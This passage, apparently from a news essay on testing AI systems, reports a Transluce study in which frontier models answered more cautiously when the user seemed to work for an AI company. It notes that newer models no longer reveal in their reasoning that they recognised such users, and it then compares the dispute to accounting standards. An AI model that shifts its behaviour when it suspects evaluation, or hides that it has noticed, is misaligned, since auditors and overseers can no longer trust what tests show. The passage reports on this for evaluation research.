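Automated tests of a model's behaviour are harder to trust. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. According to Krywko, older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't. Chiodo recommends sampling models in ordinary use, when they have no sign that anyone is testing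 them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

Faster testing would also do little to resolve the kind of disagreement that delayed accounting standards for decades. The Accounting Principles Board knew how to calculate the investment tax credit both ways, but it couldn't make companies accept one answer. AI developers and governments will likewise have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, which more computing can't settle.
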